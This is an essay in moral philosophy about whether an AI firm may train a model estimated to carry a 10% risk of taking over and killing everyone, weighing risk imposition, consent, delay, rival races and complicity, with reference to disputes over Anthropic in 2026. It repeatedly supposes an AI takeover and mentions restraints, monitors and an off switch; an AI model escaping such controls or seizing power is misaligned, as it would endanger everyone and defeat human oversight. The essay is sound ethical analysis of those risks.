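In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that AI could kill everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes the same post, in which Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell,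 2026) reports that Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing very capable AIs, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees are generally more worried.

An interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk.

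These estimates cover different things. Amodei's answer could include disasters that most people survive, and Hubinger's figure covers every AI that anyone builds in ten years. The running case is more extreme because its firm accepts a 10% risk from a single model. If Hubinger's 10% were split equally among ten models, each would carry a risk of about 1%.

Not everyone in the field takes such numbers seriously. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes the probability of complete extinction as too low to be worth discussing. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that AI agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. He is still furious with the developers because, he writes, they believe they are building a weapon of mass destruction that they probably can't keep from going off by accident, and they have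 no interest in stopping.

The second half of that charge is unfair to many of the staff. Marks writes that plenty of them desperately want to slow down, and 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. The first half has some force even if the developers are wrong about the danger. Someone who points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing that one of its ten chambers is loaded, deserves blame even if all ten were empty.

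With the world's population at about 8.2 billion, the firm's gamble costs 820 million lives in expectation. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, which makes this more than thirteen years' worth of the world's deaths. Even a 1% risk amounts to 82 million, close to the toll of the Second World War. (Of course, no model would actually kill 82 million people in this way. It would kill everybody or nobody.)

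Multiplying a probability by a number of deaths can give strange results. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 8,000 expected deaths. He hesitates to call such a risk wrong on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. That disagreement doesn't help the firm, because a 10% chance is not tiny. It is more than 30,000 times the limit that the makers of the first atomic bomb reportedly set. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton in 1959, they would have given up if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

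### Does a rule against killing forbid risking lives?

Most people think that we may not kill one person to save five. It is less clear what this implies about giving one person a small chance of dying.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how small a chance of killing someone has to be before imposing it stops violating that person's rights. If no chance is small enough, nobody may drive, fly a plane over a town or light a fire in a terraced house. Otherwise, we need a way of saying which chances are small enough. Nozick considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and treating an act as a rights violation once the product reaches a certain level. But stealing a penny from someone also violates their rights, and a level low enough to forbid that theft would forbid driving too, because even a minute chance of death is worse than losing a penny. Raising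 the level enough to allow driving would also allow petty theft.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a similar problem to defend AI development. We might run somebody over on the way to work, give a friend the flu, or even catch a disease outdoors that ends up wiping out humanity. So merely risking other people's deaths can't be wrong. Decker thinks that once we argue about which risks are too high, we have accepted consequentialism.

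People who believe in rights can care about probabilities without thinking that only outcomes matter. A judge who convicts people when there is no reasonable doubt knows that a few of them will be innocent, and she would convict fewer innocent people if she demanded more evidence. She has to decide how much risk of error to accept, but she can still refuse to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, however many people the riot would kill.

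They can also explain why driving is acceptable. Nearly everyone benefits from roads, and most drivers impose about as much risk on others as others impose on them. The risk is also low. Traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. The firm's AI exposes each of us to a 10% risk, which is about 700 times the yearly risk from traffic.

Some risks clearly violate people's rights, even if we can't say exactly where the line is. Nozick's puzzle shows how hard it is to draw, and a believer in rights may never find an exact answer. But we also know that a man with no hair is bald without knowing how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger with a ten-chambered revolver violates the stranger's rights, even if the gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out. The firm imposes the same one-in-ten risk of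 death on everyone.

Unlike the man with the revolver, who offers his victim nothing, the firm hopes to cure diseases that will otherwise kill many of the people it endangers.

### Prospects and outcomes

Some philosophers think we should judge a risk like the firm's gamble by whether it is a good bet for each person it affects. Others think this approach overlooks the people who lose the bet.

They disagree about how to apply T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Contractualism requires us to compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so a million people's headaches can't outweigh one person's death. When an act is risky, the *ex ante* test bases a person's complaint on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while the *ex post* test bases it on what actually happens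 to the people who end up worst off.

Johann Frick, who defends a version of the ex ante test, illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Any parent who cared only about their own child would probably choose the second vaccine, and on the ex ante test we may use it, because it gives every child better prospects. But we can expect about 1,000 children to die if we do. On the ex post test, each of those children has a far stronger complaint than any child would have about a limp, so we have to use the first vaccine.

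Sophia Reibetanz argued that if we know someone will die under a principle, that person's complaint should count in full, even though we can't yet say who it is. Otherwise we could make almost any sacrifice acceptable by choosing the victims at random. For example, scientists might pick 1,000 of the million children by lottery and kill them in experiments that save the rest. Each child has excellent prospects before the lottery. Frick replies that we must be able to justify every step when we take it, and once the lottery is over, nobody could justify the experiments to the children it picked. Once the children have had the vaccine, nobody has to do anything further to the unlucky ones.

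Frick's reply applies to the firm, because it too acts in steps. Even if training the AI was a good bet for everyone, the firm needs a new justification when it lifts the restraints, and another when it sees the warning signs and leaves the AI running. At those points it can't rely on the prospects people had before training.

In terms of life expectancy, the training was a good bet for someone only if the extra years the AI could give them outweighed the risk of death. Suppose they have L years left to live without the AI, and the AI will give them x extra years if it doesn't take over. With a 10% chance of immediate death, they can expect to live longer with the AI only if 0.9 × (L + x) is more than L, which means x must be more than L/9.

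| Person | Years left without the AI | Expected years lost to the 10% risk | Extra years needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy child | 75 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| A healthy adult of 35 | 45 | 4.5 | 5 |
| A patient with terminal cancer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 (about six weeks) |

So the bet is attractive to the patient if the AI has any real chance of finding a cure, but the child needs the AI to add more than eight years to an ordinary lifespan. If the AI would only cure some rare disease, nearly everyone could reject the bet. But if it would let people live for 1,000 years, the healthy adult could expect to live longer by accepting any chance of death below about 95%. I doubt that many people would accept a risk close to that, which suggests that we care about more than our expected number of years.

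In a takeover, the ex post test gives everyone the same complaint against the firm as the ex ante test does. Defenders of the ex post test usually discount a complaint by the chance that anyone at all will suffer the harm. With the vaccine, it is practically certain that some children will die, so their complaints are not discounted. But the firm's AI would kill everybody or nobody, so the chance that anybody dies is the same as each person's own chance, 10%.

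Suppose another project were certain to kill a randomly chosen tenth of humanity. The expected number of deaths is the same as in the firm's gamble, but under the ex post test 820 million people have full-strength complaints, so this project comes out much worse than the firm's. Yet many people would think the firm's gamble is at least as bad, because it could leave no survivors and no future generations. A test that compares only individual complaints therefore seems to leave out something important about extinction.

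### Should we all stay at home?

Many of the firm's critics would say that it isn't permitted to do harm just because it expects to do more good. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill (2021) argued that this view makes it hard to justify even running an ordinary errand.

Suppose you drive to the shops and hold up a few other drivers. Some of them get home a little later, and at least one couple conceives a different child as a result. That child grows up, drives, marries and has children, and after a few generations your trip has changed the lives of enormous numbers of people. Some will die in accidents that would never have happened if you had stayed at home, and others will avoid accidents that would have killed them. You can't know who they will be, but there will almost certainly be many people in both groups.

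For a consequentialist, the good and bad effects roughly cancel out, as far as you can tell. But if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, neither saving some people nor getting a pint of milk can make up for harming others. So it seems you should stay at home and do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill call this the paralysis argument. We obviously aren't required to live like that, so they present the argument as a problem for the doctrine of doing and allowing.

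The firm's managers could try to take advantage of this by arguing that if the constraint against doing harm forbids training the AI, it also forbids buying milk, so nobody should take the constraint seriously.

Unruh replied in 2023 that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when your action increases somebody's risk of harm, given what you could know beforehand. Driving to the shops slightly endangers pedestrians along the way, so you need a reason to do it. But it doesn't make any particular person in the distant future more likely to die, because it is just as likely to save them, so they have no complaint that you could have taken into account. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Unruh's condition the other way round, which seems to be a slip, since the stricter standard would then apply to the drive.)

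This reply doesn't help the firm, whose staff estimated beforehand that the training would give everyone a 10% chance of being killed. The firm's best response would be that the AI also lowers other risks. A patient who will die within a year without a cure may be less likely to die soon if the firm goes ahead, in which case the firm hasn't increased the patient's overall risk. But it has increased the overall risk to a healthy child, who faces little other risk of dying soon. So on Unruh's view, the constraint could apply to what the firm does to the child even if not to what it does to the patient.

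### What would be a good enough reason?

To rely on double effect, the firm still has to meet Mangan's fourth condition, which requires a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Whether the expected benefits justify the risk depends on more than the size of the good and the bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that Peter Cataldo found in the Catholic tradition, including how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is and how strong the agent's duty is to prevent it. The firm can point out that the deaths are unlikely and that they would come months after the training, through the AI's own decision. But an effect could hardly be worse than the death of everyone alive. These deaths also depend entirely on what the firm does, and it has a stronger duty than anyone else to prevent them because it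 is making the AI that would cause them.

If we simply counted lives, the AI would have to save more than 820 million in expectation to justify the risk. There is a 90% chance that it won't take over, so it would have to save about 911 million people in that case. If it halved the world's annual deaths, this would take about thirty years. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but enthusiasts expect extraordinary things of AI. A consequentialist who shared their hopes might think the firm should go ahead, at least if the only alternative were never to build such an AI.

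But the doctrine isn't meant to treat killing people and failing to save them as equally bad. Foot thought that we may not start a flood to stop a fire, even if the fire would kill more people. If an AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 820 million. At best, it would otherwise save everyone, which comes to about 7.4 billion people in expectation, or nine times as many. So if killing one person is more than nine times as hard to justify as failing to save one, no benefit to the present population could justify the risk. Many people believe that we may not kill one person even to save ten, so this isn't an extreme assumption. With a 1% risk, the threshold would be 99 instead of nine.

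The people the firm endangers are the same people the AI might save. This argument's assumption that they are like strangers in the path of the flood, who get nothing out of it, is therefore not quite true. When an operation has a 10% risk of killing the patient, nobody demands that the surgeon expect to save nine times as many lives as she risks.

Counting future people would make the firm's task much harder. Häggström quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. If their not being born counts as a loss, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of a thousand trillion lives. Häggström thinks this calculation is unnecessary, since the lives of people who already exist are enough to condemn the gamble. Some utilitarians would also count the benefits to conscious AIs that outlived us, an approach that AI Frontiers' *Suicidal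 Compassion* (2026) criticizes.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. He argues that AI might save us from the many other things that threaten to destroy us. The firm's 10% risk is too high even for him. Häggström also warns against applying the limit to one model at a time. If developers accept a 2% risk with every release, humanity probably won't survive the thirty-fifth, and at 10% it probably won't survive the seventh.

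### The taxi and the operation

Both sides of this debate often rely on comparisons. Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with two members of your family when a drawbridge begins to rise ahead. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that would kill everyone in the car. You would of course say no. Häggström thinks AI companies have even more reason to hold back, because they endanger billions of people instead of four, have no reliable estimate of the risk, and, unlike the driver, haven't asked the people at risk.

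Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for a condition that will otherwise kill you, which is a much more favourable comparison for the developers. Most of us will die from ageing or disease, and an AI might be able to prevent that. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, and argues that accepting a high risk of catastrophe could often be good for them. Decker agrees, and thinks that everyone now alive would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

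Decker also makes the much worse argument that extinction only changes when people die, since they would all have died anyway. The same is true of murder. And if it doesn't matter when people die, it also doesn't matter whether the AI cures them, since a cure only delays death.

Each comparison leaves something out. The taxi case makes the firm look sillier than it is, because nobody would build a superintelligence to save five minutes. A closer comparison would add a fourth passenger who is having a heart attack and will die unless he reaches a hospital soon. Then it isn't obvious that the driver should refuse to jump. The answer depends on what the other passengers say, who they are, and whether there is another bridge.

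In the surgery case, we assume the patient has agreed to the operation. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation is clearly in his interests, and she certainly may not operate on everyone in the hospital just because most of them would have agreed. Decker may be right about what people would choose, but he is guessing. Doctors rely on such a guess when a patient is unconscious and will die before he wakes up, whereas the firm could ask the public.

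A firm couldn't ask everyone for consent, and some people would refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out a problem with extending informed consent from medicine to large engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, nobody will ever build a railway, but without a veto people can't opt out, so we shouldn't call their agreement informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks for the weaker standard of democratic approval by voters who understand the risk. This seems about right for railways, where a majority can reasonably outvote people who don't want one. It is less clear that a majority can agree to a 10% chance of death on behalf of a minority, or that voters in the country where a firm is based can agree to it on behalf of the rest of the world. Still, a firm that hasn't asked anyone can't defend itself by saying the standard is too high.

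The operation also puts the risk on the same person whose life it might save. When the firm trains its AI, a healthy six-year-old bears the same risk as a seventy-year-old with cancer, mostly for the benefit of people like the seventy-year-old. The child might also benefit seventy years later, but would have lived those years without the AI. To the six-year-old, the firm is more like a doctor who injects a healthy child with an experimental drug because it might help patients in the next ward. We don't allow doctors to do that when the risk of death is anywhere near 10%.

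The firm's staff and their children would also die in a takeover. This shows that the staff aren't exploiting other people while keeping themselves safe, and it is some evidence that they honestly think the gamble is worth it. But sharing a risk doesn't justify imposing it on others, just as a taxi driver who tries to jump a gap in a bridge isn't justified in endangering his passengers because he is in the car too.

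### Is there another bridge?

Both comparisons depend on what happens if we wait. We would let the driver take a bigger risk with the heart patient in the car if there were no other way to the hospital than if there were another bridge ten minutes away. A surgeon shouldn't perform a dangerous operation today if a much safer version will be available next month and the patient can easily wait.

We can estimate how much safer the AI would have to become for waiting to be worthwhile. Suppose that, unless it took over, the AI would prevent every death in the world from the day it was ready, which is the assumption most favourable to the firm. About 60 million people die each year, and there is a 90% chance that the AI would not take over, so each year of delay would lose 54 million lives in expectation. That is about two-thirds of 1% of the world's population. If another year of safety work would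 reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save 82 million lives in expectation, so the firm should wait. If the AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the firm should wait even for a reduction of a third of a percentage point.

This calculation gives no extra weight to killing, so Bostrom and Decker should be able to accept it. It also gives a reason to stop waiting eventually. Once the risk was 1%, say, and another year of work would reduce it only to 0.9%, the delay would lose far more lives than it saved. Bostrom favours a pause in many circumstances. His advice is roughly to hurry until such an AI is within reach, then wait a short time before fully deploying it. Decker compares building the AI at a substantial risk with never building it, and so doesn't consider waiting.

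The cancer patient may be unmoved by these numbers, because waiting a year is safer for nearly everybody else but the patient will be dead by then. This complaint is real, and stronger than the comparison with the driver's five minutes suggested. But the patient is asking other people to bear a risk for the patient's sake, and there are limits to what anyone can ask. Someone who needs a kidney will also die without one, but doctors can't take one from a person who refuses.

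Waiting helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. If the firm did nothing during the year, or the danger moved elsewhere, the delay would lead to deaths and bring no benefit. The managers may say that a rival would use the year to build the same AI less carefully. That would be a reason to deny that waiting reduces the risk at all.

### Slowing down at one's own expense

Even an agent who has a good enough reason to cause harm as a side effect should cause as little as possible. The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) thought this required more than good intentions. In his view, soldiers who attack a military target must try to spare nearby civilians, and must accept some extra danger to themselves to do so. One of his examples is the Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France during the Second World War. They flew very low so that they could aim better, even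 though this made them easier to shoot down.

Developers could reduce the danger to other people by giving up time, money or their lead over competitors. The AIs that worry Newport are agents with hacking tools that run for days without supervision, and he believes Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on these with almost no effect on their expected revenue. He may be too optimistic, but if he is even roughly right, a developer who carried on would be like a pilot who could spare a village by flying slightly lower but did not make the effort.

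Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks developers can make the risk very small with the right choices. He opposes a general pause but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

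If he is right, developers have less of an excuse for taking large risks. Someone who must either roll the dice or let a patient die can say that he didn't choose the odds, but a firm has chosen the higher risk if it could reduce its risk from 10% to 1% by working more slowly and doesn't.

Anthropic has accepted some delays. Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had called for a slowdown in a September essay, according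 to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate of how much this delays the danger. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would make more difference if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, delaying full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting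 period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing to do is stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

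But if Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop criminals from stealing the model, or to find a fault in its training, it may make the model considerably safer even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only two or three days. Nobody has published an estimate of how much safer. The forecast is stronger evidence against the idea that such delays will provide enough time to solve the hardest problems. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate that agreement.

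The forecast also weakens the common objection that delay would postpone AI's benefits. If pausing the training postpones the benefits by only about as long as it postpones the dangers, patients would wait two or three days longer for their cures. Even if the AI would prevent every death in the world, fewer than half a million people would die because of a three-day delay, and the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 15,000. Walzer's demand is about what agents give up themselves, and six weeks of a commercial lead is a real sacrifice. But a developer hasn't done enough if its precautions leave a 10% risk that more time could reduce, just as an airman hasn't done enough if he flies slightly lower and still expects to destroy half the village.

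The firm in the running case has its weakest justification when the warning signs appear, because the staff could at least stop the AI for a week and investigate. That would cost the firm some revenue, and some patients might die without the AI. But even an AI that prevented every death in the world would save only a little over a million people in a week. On a simple count of lives, the firm should stop the AI if a week's investigation would remove even a one-in-7,000 chance that the AI kills everyone.

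## Does it matter that a rival would have built it, or that thousands took part?

Managers who refuse to wait usually argue that if their firm hadn't built the AI, a rival would have, and people would have died anyway. Their staff can offer a similar excuse, since thousands of people worked on the AI and it would have turned out much the same without any one of them.

### A torturer with a substitute

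Some proposed definitions of doing harm depend on what would have happened otherwise, and these would support the managers' defense. The case of the king who refused to feed his brother shows that we can't simply ask whether the victim would have died if the agent had never existed. We might instead ask whether the victim would have died if the agent had been somewhere else.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Howard-Snyder rejects this version with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home sick, his colleague Hans would have done the same to the victim at the same time. This test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, but he obviously killed the victim. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to step in doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong.

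Alan Donagan proposed that an agent only allows a harm if it would still have come about had the agent left nature to take its course, perhaps because they were asleep or in a trance. But Hans would also have stepped in if the agent had been asleep. Jonathan Bennett gave a different counterexample, in which Henry has a muscle spasm that will make his hand hit an alarm button unless he suppresses it. The alarm would go off if he were in a trance, so Donagan's test implies that he actively keeps it silent by suppressing the spasm, although he seems only to refrain from setting it off.

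Shelly Kagan examines a series of these tests and rejects them. The last refinement counts an agent as doing harm if the harm wouldn't have happened had the agent not behaved in that particular way. This fails to separate doing harm from allowing it. If I watch Maude drown when I could have saved her, she wouldn't have drowned if I had behaved differently, so the test counts me as having done harm.

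The tests that Franz passes have an absurd result when applied to AI companies. Suppose two firms are each ready to build a lethal AI if the other doesn't. One of them builds it and everyone dies. Under these tests, that firm merely allowed the deaths, because the other would have caused them, and since the other firm built nothing, nobody did any harm.

Howard-Snyder raised a similar case against Bennett's own test, which counts the agent's alternatives. An assassin called Sassan shoots and kills Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Most of Sassan's alternatives would also have left Victor dead, so Bennett's test seems to imply that Sassan only let him die. Bennett replied that we should ask why Victor died *when he did*, since Baxter would have needed a little longer. But we can change the case so that Baxter would have fired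 at the same moment.

Bennett's point about timing is more useful in the AI case than in the assassin case, because rival companies rarely finish at the same moment. If the firm's AI kills everyone two years before a rival's would have, the firm has taken two years from each of 8.2 billion people. That is 16.4 billion years of life, or about 219 million lifetimes of 75 years.

### When the rival builds one too

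Hans doesn't torture the victim if Franz does so first, but an AI company that hears about a competitor's new model usually keeps working on its own.

Suppose the firm's AI would carry a 10% risk of takeover, and there is a 60% chance that a rival will train an equally dangerous one. If the firm declines to train its AI, the risk is 6%. If the firm goes ahead and the rival then gives up, the risk is 10%, so the firm has added four percentage points, or 328 million deaths in expectation. If the rival is still 60% likely to train its AI and the two risks are independent, the total is about 15.4%, and the firm has added more than nine points. "They would have died anyway" is fully true only if the rival was certain to build an equally dangerous AI just as soon, and would drop it on learning that the firm had gone first.

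Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else will take it otherwise. Glover thought that people who care only about outcomes must sometimes accept this reasoning, but that they accept it too quickly and tend to forget side effects, such as how a refusal may influence other people. If a leading AI researcher resigns, the lab may easily find a replacement, but colleagues and politicians may take notice.

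Even if a rival would certainly have built the AI, that wouldn't change what the firm did. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers a case like that of two assassins who fire fatal bullets at the same moment, so that each can truthfully say the victim would have died anyway. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act by itself makes nobody worse off. If two firms each release an AI that would have killed everyone by itself, the firms have together killed everyone, and neither can use the other as an excuse.

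### The careful firm

A firm may offer a better version of the excuse by arguing that somebody is going to build very powerful AI, and that the world is safer with the firm in the race because it is more careful than its competitors. This version doesn't rely on the rival's AI being equally dangerous.

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs a job, can get one at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, but he opposes this work. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research much more eagerly. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job, and that this advice ignores how much it matters to a person which projects are his own. Many people will feel that George is free to refuse, though they might also forgive him for accepting.

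George would make the world safer by working slowly. But a careful AI firm has to keep up with its competitors to have any influence on them, and keeping up may make everyone go faster.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on this. Suppose the chance of a takeover without the careful firm is 20%. The careful firm's AI carries a 10% risk, the firm has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first such AI matters. If the firm joins the race and nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 15%. But if its competitors hurry and their risk rises from 20% to 30%, the benefit disappears. If the careful firm has only a one-in-four chance of finishing first, a rise in its competitors' risk to just over 23% cancels the benefit. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a firm that wants to take part has a strong incentive to believe the favourable ones.

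### At the switch or in the driver's seat

Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer it away from five people, onto a track where it will kill one. She thought it permissible for him to do so, since he will kill either one person or five. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would kill one person by turning the trolley but would only let five die by doing nothing. Most people think she may turn it, which is a difficulty for the view that killing is much harder to justify than letting die.

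A careful firm that had no part in starting the race can compare itself to the bystander, and in one way its position is better. The person on the side track dies so that others can live, but if the firm really reduces the risk from 20% to 15%, it does so for the same people it endangers. None of them can complain that the firm made them more likely to die, and on Unruh's view the special constraint on doing harm wouldn't apply.

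Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander. In 2008 she added a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where it would kill the bystander herself. Few of us would choose this, and Thomson argued that we therefore have no right to turn the trolley onto a stranger, just as we may not steal someone's wallet to give to charity. She thought this was true even when the third option wasn't available. William FitzPatrick replied that we aren't morally required to make such an extreme sacrifice, and that there are still compelling reasons to save the greater number. His reply is less useful to a company, because making its work safer usually means sacrificing money or a commercial lead, and a company can be morally required to give those up.

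If the firm helped to start the race, it is more like the driver. It created part of the 20% risk, so it can't treat the whole risk as other people's doing. Like the poisoner who can still warn her victim, it owes people more than a bystander does. Staying in the race may still be right, because steering may be the best thing it can now do for them. But steering well wouldn't excuse its part in starting the race, just as it wouldn't excuse a driver for speeding. Foot's driver also can't stop, whereas the firm can stop its own AI, even if it can't stop anyone else's.

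### The argument over Anthropic

In November 2026 this became a public quarrel about Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

The statement was published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers complained that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and people who want to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said they all saw the danger of a company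 that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if companies like his didn't build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would build it instead, but that building it too fast would be reckless. His second essay described a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a careful one because they want to attract the same staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He thinks the world can be at less risk with Anthropic than without it. He also admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

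That admission concedes the critics' main factual point but doesn't settle the argument. Acceleration could still be justified if the safety practices spread widely enough. Amodei's evidence that they spread comes from his own experience of hiring, and it is better evidence that competitors copy popular practices than that they copy practices that put them at a disadvantage. A company can recruit more easily if it promises to publish safety research, but it could lose the race if it promises to stop training when a model looks dangerous.

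This is why the charge about the dropped commitments matters more than the charge of hypocrisy. A firm can consistently warn of a race and join it to make it safer. But the argument for joining depends on the firm remaining more careful than the others when care puts it at a disadvantage. There is reason for pessimism about this. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, AI development speeds up when developers loosen their commitments, which gives them a further incentive to loosen them. Anthropic's defenders can point to the training delay it announced later in November. The company also told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", but a company with stronger safeguards than others can still make all of them go faster.

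The company is also awkwardly placed to judge its own case. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and has been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. George the chemist would likewise be less convincing if he had become the laboratory's most productive weapons researcher and were selling shares in it.

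In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) praised Anthropic for assessing both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other developers exist. A firm needs the marginal figure to judge whether the world would be safer without it, and the absolute figure to judge how likely its own AI is to kill people. A firm that looked only at the marginal figure would be reasoning like Franz, who added nothing to the danger his victim was in.

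### A thousand torturers

There is some truth in the excuse that no single person did it, because large organisations build modern AI and most of their staff could leave without changing much. Parfit devised a case to show why this excuse isn't enough. At first, each of a thousand torturers inflicts terrible pain on one victim. Later, each presses a button that increases the pain of all thousand victims by an amount too small for anyone to notice. The victims suffer just as much as before. Each torturer can now say that nobody would feel any difference if he stopped, but the torturers are surely acting as wrongly as they did before.

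Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances when a great many lives are at stake. If a nuclear power station had a million parts and its engineers ignored every one-in-a-million fault, they could expect a disaster. An AI researcher may raise the chance of extinction by only one in a million, which is too little to measure but can still matter.

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally do their part in a joint project are accountable for the harm the group does, even if their own part made no difference to it. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, in which more than a thousand planes took part. The city would have burned even if one of the crews had not flown.

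The firm's staff share a plan to build a powerful AI, and everyone who knowingly works on that plan is, on Kutz's view, accountable for what it does to people. But the Dresden crews set out to destroy a city, whereas the firm's staff set out to cure diseases. What they do together is take a gamble, so this is what each of them has to answer for. An employee who hasn't heard about the 10% estimate has a much better excuse than a tail gunner who knew where the bombs were going. (Kutz signed the statement against Anthropic, as did Jeff McMahan, though the text does not mention killing or complicity.)

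### The firm as a culprit

Sometimes a firm does what none of its managers would have done alone. Suppose the firm will lift its AI's restraints only if three safety checks pass, and three managers vote on each check separately.

| | Was the training data clean? | Do the monitors work? | Does the off switch work? | Would lift the restraints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
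| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The firm does |

Suppose three managers vote on three checks, and each manager thinks a different check has failed. Every check passes by two votes to one, even though no manager thinks they all passed. Christian List and Philip Pettit use puzzles like this to argue that an organisation can hold views that differ from those of its members, and can be an agent in its own right.

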